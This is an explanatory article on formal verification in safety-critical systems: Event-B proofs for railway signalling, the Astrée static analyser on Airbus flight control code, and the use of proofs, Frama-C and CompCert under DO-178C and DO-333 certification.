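Suppose a signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching, and wants to move a switch just beyond the signal. If the switch moves under the train, the train may derail. Say that any train stops within 400 metres and 40 seconds once its driver sees the signal turn red. The interlocking then needs two rules. If a train is within some distance of the signal, longer than 400 metres, the switch must stay locked for more than 40 seconds after the cancellation. If sensors detect a train beyond the signal, the switch must stay locked until the train has gone.

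A train farther away stops before the signal. A nearer one stops while the switch is still locked, and if it has passed the signal by then, the sensors keep the switch locked. This covers every case if the brakes perform as stated, drivers can see the signal from more than 400 metres away, and the sensors miss nothing. Each of these assumptions becomes a requirement on a particular part of the railway, and an accident is possible if any one of them is not met.

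Engineers first write the argument in ordinary language and discuss it with the designers. They then translate it into Event-B, a variant of B that describes events in the world as well as in software, such as a train moving, a signaller cancelling a route or a timer running out. The proof shows that no event can break the safety property. On one project, CLEARSY's engineers discovered only at this stage that a train rolling slightly backwards before it braked could make the braking calculation wrong. Nobody had checked whether the track was steep enough for this to happen, though it probably wasn't.

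New York City Transit commissioned such a proof for the Flushing line's new control system, which Thales was supplying (CLEARSY, 2013). A second New York project reused the models and took half the effort. Lecomte and colleagues say that each model is only a page or two long and that Paris now uses the approach for all its new automatic lines.

RATP had a different reason to want one. It had worked with several suppliers on a common specification, Octys, so that it could combine equipment from different companies. Some of the safety constraints rested only on expert review, because the suppliers would not reveal the reasoning behind them to competitors. Bonvoisin explains that RATP decided to have the constraints formally assessed with Event-B because a future supplier might misinterpret them.

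These proofs do not cover the code, which still needs its own proof. They do rely less on human judgement than the work on Line 14, where people had to decide whether the B model specified the right behaviour. For example, Alstom's Urbalis 400 software had already been proved to match its specification when engineers built Event-B models to relate the train positions in its calculations to the positions of real trains.

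### Where proof did not become normal

The published projects that built train control software with B were nearly all for metros. On main lines, proof has mostly been used later in the process, to check data or a finished interlocking. Lecomte and colleagues, who have good reason to be optimistic, wrote in 2020 that industrial use of formal methods was still the exception.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how common proof is in railway signalling. Ferrari and ter Beek collected 328 research papers on formal methods in railways from 1989 to 2020. About two fifths concerned interlockings and about half used model checking, but those figures describe research rather than use on railways. Garavel and Graf list 30 success stories, many of them from railways, and exclude failures by design. X2RAIL-2, a European project that ran from 2017 to 2021, surveyed the signalling industry and found that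 the main obstacle was the steep learning curve. Formal methods had a reputation for being too hard for ordinary engineers.

Research has gone further than everyday practice. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* describes a field demonstration with Thales in which ProB ran a B model that controlled real trains under an advanced form of ETCS, responding to each event within 0.14 seconds. Ter Beek and colleagues found only one current project in the European rail research programme that mentions formal methods. They take this as a sign that the methods have moved from research into ordinary use, though it could also mean that funders have lost interest.

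They know of no published account of a railway project where formal methods failed. They suspect that there were some, because companies ended pilot projects and apparently never adopted the results. In their experience, signalling companies also sometimes stopped using formal methods after a merger, when a large company imposed its own process on a smaller one it had bought. The companies were already building safe products in other ways, so the loss may have gone unnoticed.

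## How does a static analyser check Airbus flight control code?

Airbus has used a static analyser called Astrée to check its flight control software. Astrée reads a program's C code and tries to prove by abstract interpretation that no run-time error can occur. It finds the invariants itself, whereas engineers on Line 14 wrote them by hand and then proved that the code preserved them. The absence of run-time errors is a much narrower property than the ones engineers prove with the B method, but proving it takes far less human work for each program.

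Computer scientists at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started writing the static analyser Astrée in November 2001. Flight control programs were growing quickly, and the software of the primary flight control computer went from 130,000 lines in the first version of the A340 to a million in the A380, according to slides by Cousot (2007).

A division by zero may halt a program. Writing past the end of an array can be worse, because the program may overwrite other data and carry on with wrong values. The C standard and the machine already define most of these errors, so nobody has to write a specification. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007, first appeared in 2003) points out that a tool can extract the conditions to check from the source code. This avoids a weak point of the work on Line 14, where people had to restate the requirements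 in mathematics.

### One family of programs

Control engineers describe much of an aircraft's flight control software in block diagrams. Each block stands for an operation, such as adding two signals or delaying one, and arrows carry the signals between blocks. A generator turns the diagrams into C, mostly as calls to short pieces of handwritten code called macros. The resulting programs all have the same form:

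```
initialise the state variables
loop forever
    read the inputs
    compute the outputs and the new state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

A tick might come every 10 milliseconds. As on Line 14, nothing interrupts the calculation. The code doesn't allocate memory while it runs, no function calls itself, and pointers are used only in simple ways. Nobody had simplified the code to suit Astrée, and Blanchet and colleagues were not allowed to ask for any change in how it was produced, even to a library function that was hard to analyse.

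Other features made the analysis difficult. Most variables keep their values from one tick to the next, and a program of 132,000 lines had about 10,000 of them. Nearly all of them affect one another, so the analyser couldn't leave out part of the program without causing false alarms. The programs also do a great deal of floating-point arithmetic, in which the computer rounds almost every result.

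Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues' *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* reports that the project's industrial user had tried a commercial general-purpose analyser, but it took too long and gave too many false alarms. An engineer has to investigate every alarm, so even a small error rate creates a lot of work. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program with 100,000 operations that could fail. If the tool wrongly warns about 1% of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms.

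The team therefore designed an analyser for this one family of programs. Its first version, in 2002, checked 10,000 lines in less than a minute without a false alarm.

### Ranges, branches and loops

Astrée starts with intervals, the ranges of values used on the toy train program, and updates them as it works through the code. The user supplies the input ranges, such as a sensor's limits.

At a test, the analyser follows both branches and then joins the results. Suppose `x` is a whole number between −5 and 10:

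```
if x < 0 then y := -x
else y := x
```

In the first branch `x` is between −5 and −1, so `y` is between 1 and 5. In the other, `y` is between 0 and 10. After the test, the analyser keeps the smallest interval that contains both, which is 0 to 10.

Loops are harder, because the analyser can't follow millions of rounds one by one. It has to find an invariant. Take this loop:

```
x := 0
loop forever
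    x := 0.5 * x + 10
```

The value of `x` goes from 0 to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. If the analyser only extended the interval to include each new value, the upper bound would keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Widening replaces a growing bound with a larger guess, which Astrée takes from a list of thresholds such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The first round gives an upper bound of 10. The next gives 15, which exceeds 10, so the analyser raises the bound to 100.

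The analyser then checks the guess. If `x` is between 0 and 100, the next value is between 10 and 60, so every round preserves `0 ≤ x ≤ 100`. This condition also holds at the start, which makes it an invariant. Further rounds without widening can bring the upper bound down to 60, then 40. The thresholds don't have to be chosen carefully, since any guess of 20 or more would work. The simplest form of widening jumps straight to infinity, which would cause a false alarm about overflow here.

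Some variables do keep growing. A program may count events, at most one per tick, and if the analyser used only intervals, it would warn that the counter could overflow. Because flights have a limited length, the user also supplies a maximum number of ticks. Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that they set it at 3.6 million for a program they analysed at Airbus, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds a tick. Astrée compares variables with a hidden count of the ticks, so it can show that such a counter never exceeds 3.6 million, well below the limit of a 32-bit integer, which can hold more than 2 billion.

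### Keeping track of relations

Intervals don't record how variables depend on each other, which caused the false alarm in the toy train program. Octagons store limits on the sum or difference of two variables, such as `step - gap ≤ 0`. From that limit, the analyser can deduce that `gap - step` can't be negative, so it no longer raises the false alarm.

Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, give an example closer to flight control. A rate limiter makes an output `y` follow an input `x`, but lets it change by no more than `d` per tick:

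```
s := y
r := x - s
if r >= d then y := s + d
else if r <= -d then y := s - d
else y := x
```

The input `x` is between −128 and 128, and `d` is between 0 and 16. The output only moves towards the input, so it can't leave the input's range. But if the analyser tracks only intervals, it has to allow for `s + d` being 16 larger than the previous output, so its upper bound on the output rises by 16 every round and never stabilises.

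An octagon records that `r + s`, which equals `x`, is at most 128. In the first branch `r` is at least `d` and so can't be negative. Therefore `s` is at most 128, and `s + d` is at most 144. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of −144. Any threshold of 144 or more is now an invariant, and Astrée's analysis stabilises at 261, which is about twice the true limit but far too small to overflow.

The time to analyse an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, so one octagon for 10,000 variables would need about a trillion steps. Astrée instead makes many small groups of variables that appear together in the code. In the 132,000-line program it made 2,600 groups of about four variables each, which would need fewer than 200,000 steps by the same estimate. Only 400 of the groups improved the result. Blanchet and colleagues kept a list of those groups and reused it in later analyses,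 which then took less time and memory.

Code generated from diagrams also tends to store the result of a test and use it much later:

```
b := (x = 0)
...
if not b then y := 1 / x
```

The division is safe only because of the link between `b` and `x`. Astrée preserves the link by keeping one set of ranges for when `b` is true and another for when it is false. The number of cases doubles with each true-or-false variable, and some groups contained 36 such variables, or about 69 billion combinations. Blanchet and colleagues limited each group to three variables, which makes eight cases, and found that this was precise enough.

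Tables cause a similar problem. Suppose a table contains 0, 2, 5 and 9, and the program divides by the difference between entry `i + 1` and entry `i`. The real differences are 2, 3 and 4. If the analyser records only that `i` is some valid position, it puts the later entry between 2 and 9 and the earlier one between 0 and 5. It then calculates a difference between −3 and 9, and because that range includes 0, it warns of a possible division by zero. If it analyses each value of `i` separately, it finds that all three divisions are safe. That takes longer, so Astrée does it only in parts of the program that the user has marked.

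### The filter

Digital filters remove unwanted components such as noise from a signal, and control programs contain many of them. A common type calculates each output from the previous two:

X′ = aX − bY + t

Here X is the latest output, Y is the one before it, and t comes from the input. Let a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, with t always between −1 and 1. X and Y both start at zero.

With intervals, the analyser has to assume the worst case for X and Y separately, so the new bound is 1.5 times the bound on X, plus 0.7 times the bound on Y, plus 1. This gives 1, 2.5, 5.45, 10.9, 21.2 and so on, nearly doubling each time. After about 140 rounds it passes the largest number single-precision arithmetic can hold. Widening can't help, because if X and Y are both between −M and M, the next bound is 2.2M + 1, which is always larger than M.

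The output of this filter never goes beyond about 9.3. Intervals fail because they allow X to be large and positive while Y is large and negative, a sudden swing that the filter can't produce.

Blanchet and colleagues used an ellipse instead. The invariant is

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

for some number k. Call the left-hand side Q. To see what one round does to it, leave out t for the moment. The new pair of outputs is aX − bY and X, and putting these into Q gives

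(aX − bY)² − a(aX − bY)X + bX² = b(X² − aXY + bY²).

So each round multiplies Q by b, which is 0.7. The square root of Q behaves like a length, and it shrinks by a factor of √0.7, or about 0.837. Adding t then lengthens it by at most 1. If the length was at most L before the round, it is at most 0.837L + 1 afterwards. That is no more than L as long as

L ≥ 1 / (1 − 0.837) ≈ 6.12, so k = L² ≈ 37.5.

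The same argument works for any filter of this form if b is between 0 and 1 and a² is less than 4b, which is what makes the curve an ellipse. In this example, a² is 2.25 and 4b is 2.8. The limit on X is the widest point of the ellipse:

|X| ≤ 2√(bk / (4b − a²)) = 2√(0.7 × 37.5 / 0.55) ≈ 13.8.

This is about 50% above the true maximum, but it easily rules out an overflow. Cousot and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Each round rotates the shape and shrinks it slightly, so a corner of a box always sticks out of the old box, whereas an ellipse has no corners to stick out.

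The algebra assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. For example, if a single-precision program adds 10²¹ to a number near 10³⁸, subtracts 10²¹ from the same number, and takes the difference between the two results, it can get zero instead of 2 × 10²¹. Astrée therefore adds the largest possible rounding error to the result of each operation. For the filter, this raises the factor of 0.837 by roughly a millionth. Astrée also calculates in floating point, so it always rounds in the direction that makes the range larger.

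Tiny rounding errors can still build up over a flight. Cousot and colleagues analyse a program that repeatedly averages values between −20 and 20. In exact arithmetic the result would stay in that range, but rounding could enlarge it by about one part in 8 million on every tick. Over 3.6 million ticks this compounds to a bound of 30.7, which exists only because flight time is limited.

Finding the ellipse took human insight. Blanchet and colleagues looked at where the analysis had no information about a variable, recognised the filter and worked out the invariant. Giving Astrée the correct range of the output would not have helped, because the loop doesn't preserve even a correct interval. Once they had added ellipses to the tool, it could apply them to every filter of this kind in every program. Most of the hard work therefore goes into the tool and benefits the whole family of programs.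 The invariant Astrée found for the main loop of the 132,000-line program contained about 82,000 separate facts, 1,900 of them ellipses.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

Blanchet and colleagues developed these methods on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they expected nearly every alarm to be false. Their earlier analyser gave 1,200 alarms on the program's 132,000 lines. After they added octagons, ellipses and other refinements, it gave 11, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes with the list of useful octagons. In November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control software, also 132,000 lines, contained no run-time errors. Two years later, Cousot and colleagues reported results without false alarms for programs of up to 400,000 lines,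 the largest of which took almost 12 hours.

The tool's designers had obtained those results themselves. In 2007, Delmas and Souyris of Airbus described how an engineer from industry used the tool on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

The engineer had to deal with every warning, because one real error can hide another. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a companion paper on the same program, Souyris and Delmas give the example of two lines that both divide by `X`, which may be zero. Astrée warns only about the first. It assumes the program stops there if `X` is zero, so `X` can't be zero on the next line.

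To trace an alarm, the engineer works backwards through the block diagram, writing the computed range on each arrow until one becomes much larger. On this program, many alarms led back to a macro that fades from one signal to another. Its inputs were between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million. A second use of the macro raised the range to the largest numbers the computer can store. No existing setting could fix this, so Airbus sent a small example to the Astrée team, who found that the tool was widening too often and added an option to reduce this. Halving the number of widening steps reduced the number of alarms to 327.

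Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between neighbouring entries, and Astrée reported a possible division by zero. The engineer marked the function so that Astrée would analyse each position in the table separately. This removed the alarms inside the function and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11 alarms.

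At least two of those 11 were not false. One concerned code of this form:

```
if p1 < 25 or p2 < 25 then s := 9216
else s := 460800 / (p1 + p2)
```

The division may be unsafe even though the program reaches it only if both numbers are at least 25, because `p1` and `p2` are hardware registers, whose values can change at any moment. The program reads them once for the test and again for the division, and by then both could be zero. Delmas and Souyris call the alarm "obviously not a false alarm" but don't explain how Airbus resolved it. Copying each register into an ordinary variable before the test would remove the problem. Alternatively, if there were evidence that the hardware never returns zero, the user could enter an input range that excludes it.

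Souyris and Delmas describe the other true alarm. The program stored a constant of about 3.1 billion in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most about 2.1 billion. Most compilers handle this predictably, but the C standard doesn't define the result. They suggest a one-line change that rewrites part of the constant.

Delmas and Souyris report that the user reduced the number of alarms to zero, while the companion paper reports this only for false alarms. The narrower claim is safer, since better analyser settings can't remove a true alarm. To remove one, someone has to change the program or justify a tighter input range.

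These results are good evidence that engineers can prove a program of this size free of run-time errors. They are weaker evidence that the proof made aircraft safer, because neither of the two true alarms is known to have caused a failure, and the papers don't compare Astrée with the tests Airbus was already running.

### What zero alarms means

If Astrée gives no alarms and the information supplied by the user is correct, the program has no run-time errors. That information includes the range of every input and the maximum length of a flight. Delmas and Souyris also had to describe functions that Astrée couldn't read, for example by stating that a sine is always between −1 and 1. They rewrote some assembly-language functions in C and removed others. If a faulty sensor sends a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies.

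The result also doesn't show that the aircraft will fly correctly. A misplaced minus sign could make the program raise the nose when the pilot pushes the stick forward, and every calculation might still be free of overflow. The analyser would give no alarm, because the C standard doesn't specify which way an elevator should move. Souyris and Delmas write that the absence of run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Airbus uses other tools to check that the program finishes its work within each tick and doesn't run out of memory.

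Still, other proofs depend on this one. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues warn in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that undefined behaviour can invalidate a proof that a program meets its requirements. For example, a program that writes past the end of an array may change a variable that that proof assumed was constant.

The guarantee also depends on Astrée itself being free of serious bugs. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that Astrée was one of only two tools that met the institute's criteria for sound analysis, according to *Fast and sound static analysis* by AbsInt, the German company that sells Astrée.

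### From research to routine use

The exact date when Airbus began using Astrée routinely is unclear. École Normale Supérieure dates its "operational application" at Airbus to the end of 2004, shortly before the A380's first flight in April 2005. AbsInt says that Airbus has used Astrée in development since 2003.

Airbus's own engineers suggest a later date. In 2007, Delmas and Souyris wrote that the next step could be to transfer the tool to the teams that develop software, which would require an industrial version with guaranteed support. They also warned that a change to a program could make the analysis too imprecise, so the supplier must be ready to adapt the tool. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues still listed the proof of no run-time errors among techniques "being validated for use in future development processes", separately from the three tools Airbus already used to meet certification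 objectives. AbsInt began selling Astrée in December 2009.

The different dates are compatible if Airbus specialists first applied the tool to particular aircraft and ordinary development teams adopted it later. By 2018, Astrée was part of a standard process. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a system at Airbus that runs Astrée automatically after programmers have written the code, along with tools that check coding rules, data flow and memory use. Airbus was then using the process on two medium-sized projects and intended to use it on all new ones. Routine use therefore began between 8 and 17 years after the start of the project, depending on what counts as routine.

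Airbus's current use of Astrée is less well documented. AbsInt still lists Airbus as a user, but doesn't say which programs Airbus now analyses. AbsInt is still developing the tool, and its *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* (2025) added support for C++23, a recent version of C++, and for a new set of coding rules published that year. Airbus probably still uses Astrée in 2026, since it built an automated process around the tool and aircraft software stays in service for decades, but the company doesn't appear to have published a recent account confirming this.

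## How can a proof replace a test in aircraft certification?

Most tests of aircraft software check that the code does what its designers asked for, whereas Astrée proves only that the code has no run-time errors. To replace one of these tests with a proof, the developers need certification credit for the proof. The aviation authority gives this credit when it accepts that the proof satisfies a verification objective in DO-178, the standard for airliner software. Version B of the standard dates from 1992 and version C from 2011.

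### From requirements to machine code

DO-178 sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. At level A a failure could cause a fatal crash, and at level E it has no effect on safety. Brahmi and colleagues at Airbus write that fly-by-wire, warning and communication software is typically at levels A to C, and maintenance software at D or E. Developers must meet more objectives at the higher levels.

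The standard leaves developers free to choose how they work, but they must produce a chain of documents and code:

1. System requirements cover the hardware and software together.
2. High-level requirements state what the software must do as a whole.
3. The design consists of an architecture, which divides the software into parts, and low-level requirements, which state what each small piece of code must do.
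4. Programmers write the source code from the design.
5. A compiler turns the source code into executable code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft.

People check most of this chain by reading. For example, reviewers confirm that the low-level requirements don't contradict each other and that they comply with the high-level ones. But under DO-178B, developers were expected to test the executable code against both levels of requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs.

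Developers must also show that they have tested enough. At levels A to C, they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran during the tests. They write the tests from the requirements, so if some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose.

At level C every statement must run at least once. At level B every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take a simplified rule for spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that reduce lift after landing:

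```
if (on_ground and armed) or manual then deploy spoilers
```

Four tests are enough:

| Test | on_ground | armed | manual | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `on_ground`, tests 1 and 3 only in `armed`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `manual`. Three conditions have eight combinations, so these four tests cover half of them. For a decision with ten conditions, testers may need only 11 of the 1,024 combinations, which leaves the other 1,013 untested.

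### Proving one function

Brahmi and colleagues explain that for conventional unit tests, engineers write the low-level requirements as informal pseudo-code, work out test values and expected results by hand, and then have the tests peer-reviewed. In unit proof, engineers instead prove that a function meets its low-level requirements.

Airbus began using unit proof in 2002 with Caveat, a tool that generates proof obligations from C code and helps engineers prove them. Moy and Ledinot report that it replaced some of the testing on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Airbus used Caveat on significant portions of the A380's Flight Control and Guidance Unit. By 2018 Caveat was obsolete, and Airbus was replacing it with Frama-C, a toolbox for analysing C programs.

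Brahmi and colleagues work through a real function from a driver for direct memory access, a technique in which a separate device copies a block of data so that the processor can do other work. The program calls the function to check whether the copy has finished. The device reports its state in a 32-bit status register, where one bit is 1 during a transfer and another is 1 if the device has detected an error.

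Engineers write the low-level requirements in a formal language that Airbus designed. In simplified form, they are:

```
read the status register exactly once

busy   =  the busy bit of the value read is 1
error  =  the error bit of the value read is 1

busy                     →  result = BUSY
not busy and error       →  result = ERROR
not busy and not error   →  result = OK
```

A program translates this into a Frama-C contract, which consists of preconditions and postconditions, and replaces the names of the bits with arithmetic. The hardware manual numbers the bits from 0 on the left to 31 on the right, so the busy bit, number 29, is worth 2² = 4, and the error bit, number 27, is worth 2⁴ = 16.

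The C code, with shorter names, is:

```
result = OK;
status = channel->SR;
if (status & 4)        result = BUSY;
else if (status & 16)  result = ERROR;
return result;
```

The second line reads the status register, `SR`. The expression `status & 4` keeps only the bit worth 4, so it equals either 4 or 0, and C treats any number except 0 as true.

Frama-C starts from the required result and works backwards, calculating what must be true before each statement for the result to be right afterwards. In the busy case the result must be `BUSY`. Going back through the code gives one condition for each path:

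```
if status & 4 ≠ 0:                        BUSY = BUSY
if status & 4 = 0 and status & 16 ≠ 0:    ERROR = BUSY
if status & 4 = 0 and status & 16 = 0:    OK = BUSY
```

The top line is true. The equations on the other two lines are false, but they don't affect the proof, because `status & 4` is never 0 in the busy case and the program can't take those paths. The cases for `ERROR` and `OK` work the same way. An automatic prover called Alt-Ergo proves all the cases without help, for all 4.3 billion values the register can hold.

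Proving that the program reads the register exactly once needs a different technique. The device can change the register at any moment, and some registers clear when read, so an extra read can do harm. Frama-C therefore replaces each read with a call to a function that adds an entry to a log. The contract requires the log to grow by exactly one entry. If the programmer had read the register again before checking the error bit, the proof would fail.

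Suppose the programmer checks the error bit before the busy bit. The function returns the right answer when a tester runs it with only the busy bit set, with only the error bit set, and with neither set. These three tests achieve full coverage, even by the level A rule, because each of the two decisions has come out both true and false. But with both bits set, the function returns `ERROR` where the requirement is `BUSY`, so the proof fails at that case. The mistake may be harmless here, because the description of the register suggests that the device never sets both bits together, but in another function the untested combination might occur in practice.

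When a function calls others, the tool replaces each of them with a stub, a stand-in that records the inputs it receives and returns arbitrary values. This keeps the proofs small and mostly automatic, but unit proof therefore misses what Souyris and colleagues call design bugs, where one function relies on a wrong assumption about what another does. In 2009 Airbus was researching proofs about groups of functions to find such bugs. The high-level requirements were still written in ordinary language, so Airbus tested the assembled software against them.

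### From negotiated exception to accepted method

When Airbus introduced unit proof, DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) explains that authorities accepted the standard as one way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. Airbus could therefore propose another way, but had to persuade the authorities that it was as good.

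Structural coverage was the hardest part of replacing tests with proofs. A proof doesn't run the code, so there is no coverage to measure. Souyris and colleagues say that Airbus argued instead that its set of proved properties was complete, and supported this with further proofs and reviews. It was easier to get certification credit for tools that calculate running time and memory use, because they replaced manual analysis. The objective stayed the same, and Airbus only had to show that the tools were reliable.

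DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, came out with DO-178C in 2011. A joint American and European committee wrote it, and the group responsible included engineers from Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, which had been trying the methods on their own software. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described a draft in 2010. Under that draft, developers who want credit for a formal method must justify three things:

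- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning.
- The analysis is sound.
- Every assumption is correct, for example about the target computer or the range of an input.

If the developers translate a requirement from ordinary language into formal notation, someone must also review whether the formal version has the same meaning, as on Line 14.

Developers who follow DO-333 no longer have to justify formal methods as an alternative to the standard. They can use formal methods for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. They can also use a formal tool just to find bugs, without claiming certification credit for it.

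NASA expected that developers and authorities would need more guidance than the supplement contained, so in 2012 it commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same two-channel flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the autopilot. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* gives the system's mode logic as an example for model checking. This logic decides, for instance, whether the aircraft holds its heading or follows a radio beam. A typical requirement would be that two such modes are never active at once, whatever the pilot selects. The examples illustrate the evidence that a developer could give to an authority, but they are not a complete certification.

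DO-333 does not eliminate testing, which Brown and colleagues write "will always remain mandatory" for executable code. One reason is that somebody has to check that the software works on the real hardware. Souyris and colleagues add that a new aircraft often has both a new computer and new software, so the huge test campaigns for the software also uncover faults in the hardware. A company that cuts those tests may find such faults later. Cofer (2019) writes in *FM@Collins* that formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

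### Four substitutes for structural coverage

Structural coverage reveals missing tests, missing requirements and useless code. Developers who replace tests with proofs must look for the same problems in other ways, and DO-333 sets out four activities for this.

A proof covers every input, so the developers only need to show that they have proved each requirement and verified each assumption. The status function has one obvious assumption, that `channel` points to a real device. Airbus uses Astrée to check several assumptions that Frama-C makes, for example that arithmetic doesn't overflow.

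**The engineer must show that the requirements are complete.** They must specify an output for every input, and the conditions for every output. The status function's two bits have four combinations. The busy case covers two, and the other two cases cover one each. If the engineer had forgotten the `OK` case, a function that returned nonsense after a successful transfer would still satisfy its contract. Frama-C detects such gaps by checking that every input falls under at least one case. The cases also must not overlap. If the engineer had left "not busy" out of the `ERROR` case, the contract would require two different results when both bits were set.

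Airbus engineers then read the contracts to confirm that they give the right value for each output. Under the 2010 draft, developers who couldn't demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage.

A function can return the right result and still have an unintended effect, such as changing a variable that belongs to another part of the program. The developers must therefore check the data flow to show that the code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs. Airbus engineers list the intended connections during the design, and a tool compares them with the code. Dassault-Aviation generates its code from diagrams, so it can rely on having shown that the generator adds no connections to those in the diagrams.

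**Find extraneous code.** This is code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Suppose the status function contained a leftover line that checked the busy bit a second time:

```
if (status & 4)        result = BUSY;
else if (status & 4)   result = OK;
else if (status & 16)  result = ERROR;
```

The program can never execute the middle assignment, because it reaches the second check only if the busy bit is 0. The leftover assignment can't affect any result, so the proof succeeds, but a coverage measurement would show that the assignment never ran.

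DO-333 requires developers to find such code by review or by an analysis that isn't formal. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find every unreachable line in every program without raising too many false alarms to be useful. At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source code to find it. The proofs narrow the search because they have already shown that any code that can run does only what the requirements allow.

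### Trusting the tools

Under DO-178, developers who rely on a tool must show the authority that they can trust it for the task it takes over, which is called tool qualification. DO-178B distinguished development tools, such as code generators, which could put an error into the software, from verification tools, which could only miss one. Formal tools counted as verification tools, so the rules for them were fairly light. Airbus met these rules for Caveat and the tools for running time and memory by defining a set of representative cases for each tool and showing that it gave the expected results. DO-178C moved tool qualification into a separate document, DO-330, which is stricter when developers use a tool's results to justify skipping other work.

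A tool's qualification applies only to a particular context, which includes the options the user selects, the computer and its operating system. Brahmi and colleagues describe how these contexts multiplied on older projects. Airbus sometimes had to maintain obsolete computers, because moving a tool to a new one meant qualifying it again. Its newer system detects when someone runs a tool in an unfamiliar context and repeats the qualification tests automatically.

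Few formal tools had ever gone through qualification, so NASA paid for a study from 2014 to 2016, with encouragement from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Wagner's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a simulated qualification of a model checker called Kind 2.

The final report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), also examines whether developers could avoid qualifying the model checker. The model checker would produce a proof certificate, a record of why its answer is correct. A separate program would check the certificate, and the authority would need to trust only that program. For the toy train program, the certificate could be the invariant `gap ≥ 0`. Finding an invariant may take a large and complicated program, but a much simpler one can check it.

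### Carrying a proof down to the machine code

A unit test runs machine code, so it can reveal a compiler mistake that a unit proof, which covers only the C code, would miss. For example, a faulty compiler might translate the status function into instructions that read the register twice, even though the engineer has proved that the C code reads it once.

Airbus avoids the problem for running time and memory by analysing the machine code itself. A tool called aiT calculates an upper limit on how long a task can take. Suppose a task goes through a loop at most eight times, and each round takes 20 or 35 microseconds, depending on a branch. The loop can't take longer than 8 × 35 = 280 microseconds. Instructions take longer when their data is not in the processor's fast memory, so aiT also needs a model of the processor. The limit may be too high, but it is never too low if the model is right.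 A test gives only the longest time observed.

StackAnalyzer calculates the most memory a task can need for its function calls. For example, a main function might need 100 bytes and call either a function that needs 200 or one that needs 50 and then calls a third that needs 300. The task would then need at most 100 + 50 + 300 = 450 bytes. If it had less, it could run out of memory in flight.

Both tools use abstract interpretation. Proving that a function returns the right result is much harder on machine code, so engineers prove it on the source code and then have to show that the compiler preserved this property. They can compare the source with the machine code and choose compiler options that keep the two similar in structure, which usually means giving up some optimisations that make programs faster.

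The designers of the C compiler CompCert proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. They proved this once for all programs, so users can turn on optimisations without comparing the results. The proof doesn't cover the whole compiler. According to the CompCert website, a 2023 release fixed minor problems in the unverified part that first reads the C code. The proof also doesn't protect against hardware faults during operation, which the coded processor on Line 14 can detect.

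Airbus became interested in CompCert early. In 2011, Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues evaluated it for level A flight control software and compared the speed of its compiled code with that of code from Airbus's existing compiler. In 2018, Airbus was still transferring CompCert to working projects. Blazy (2025), one of CompCert's designers, lists emergency power generators and navigation algorithms for flight control among its commercial uses.

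In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus, which owns half of the aircraft's maker, ATR. In *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), AbsInt reports that this was the first time developers could claim credit under DO-178C for using a particular compiler. The credit is for showing that properties of the source code still hold in the machine code. Proofs about the source can then replace some of the tests on the executable, including some tests against low-level requirements. AbsInt sells CompCert, but the rules it describes are those Brown and colleagues set out in their draft 16 years earlier.

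### What the companies saved

In 2013, Moy and Ledinot reported that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. When a programmer changes a function, the tool can rerun the proof automatically. Moy and Ledinot gave no figures for Airbus. But in 2018, Brahmi and colleagues wrote that the effect of proof and static analysis on efficiency was still limited, because engineers spent so much time preparing the inputs for each tool.

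Airbus therefore redesigned the whole process, aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Engineers now write the architecture and low-level requirements once, in formal languages, and programs generate most of what the tools need. These programs can turn the same requirement into either a contract for a proof or the expected results for a test, so a project can choose the better method for each function. Functions in assembly language and some in less standard C still need tests, but the tester only has to choose the inputs.

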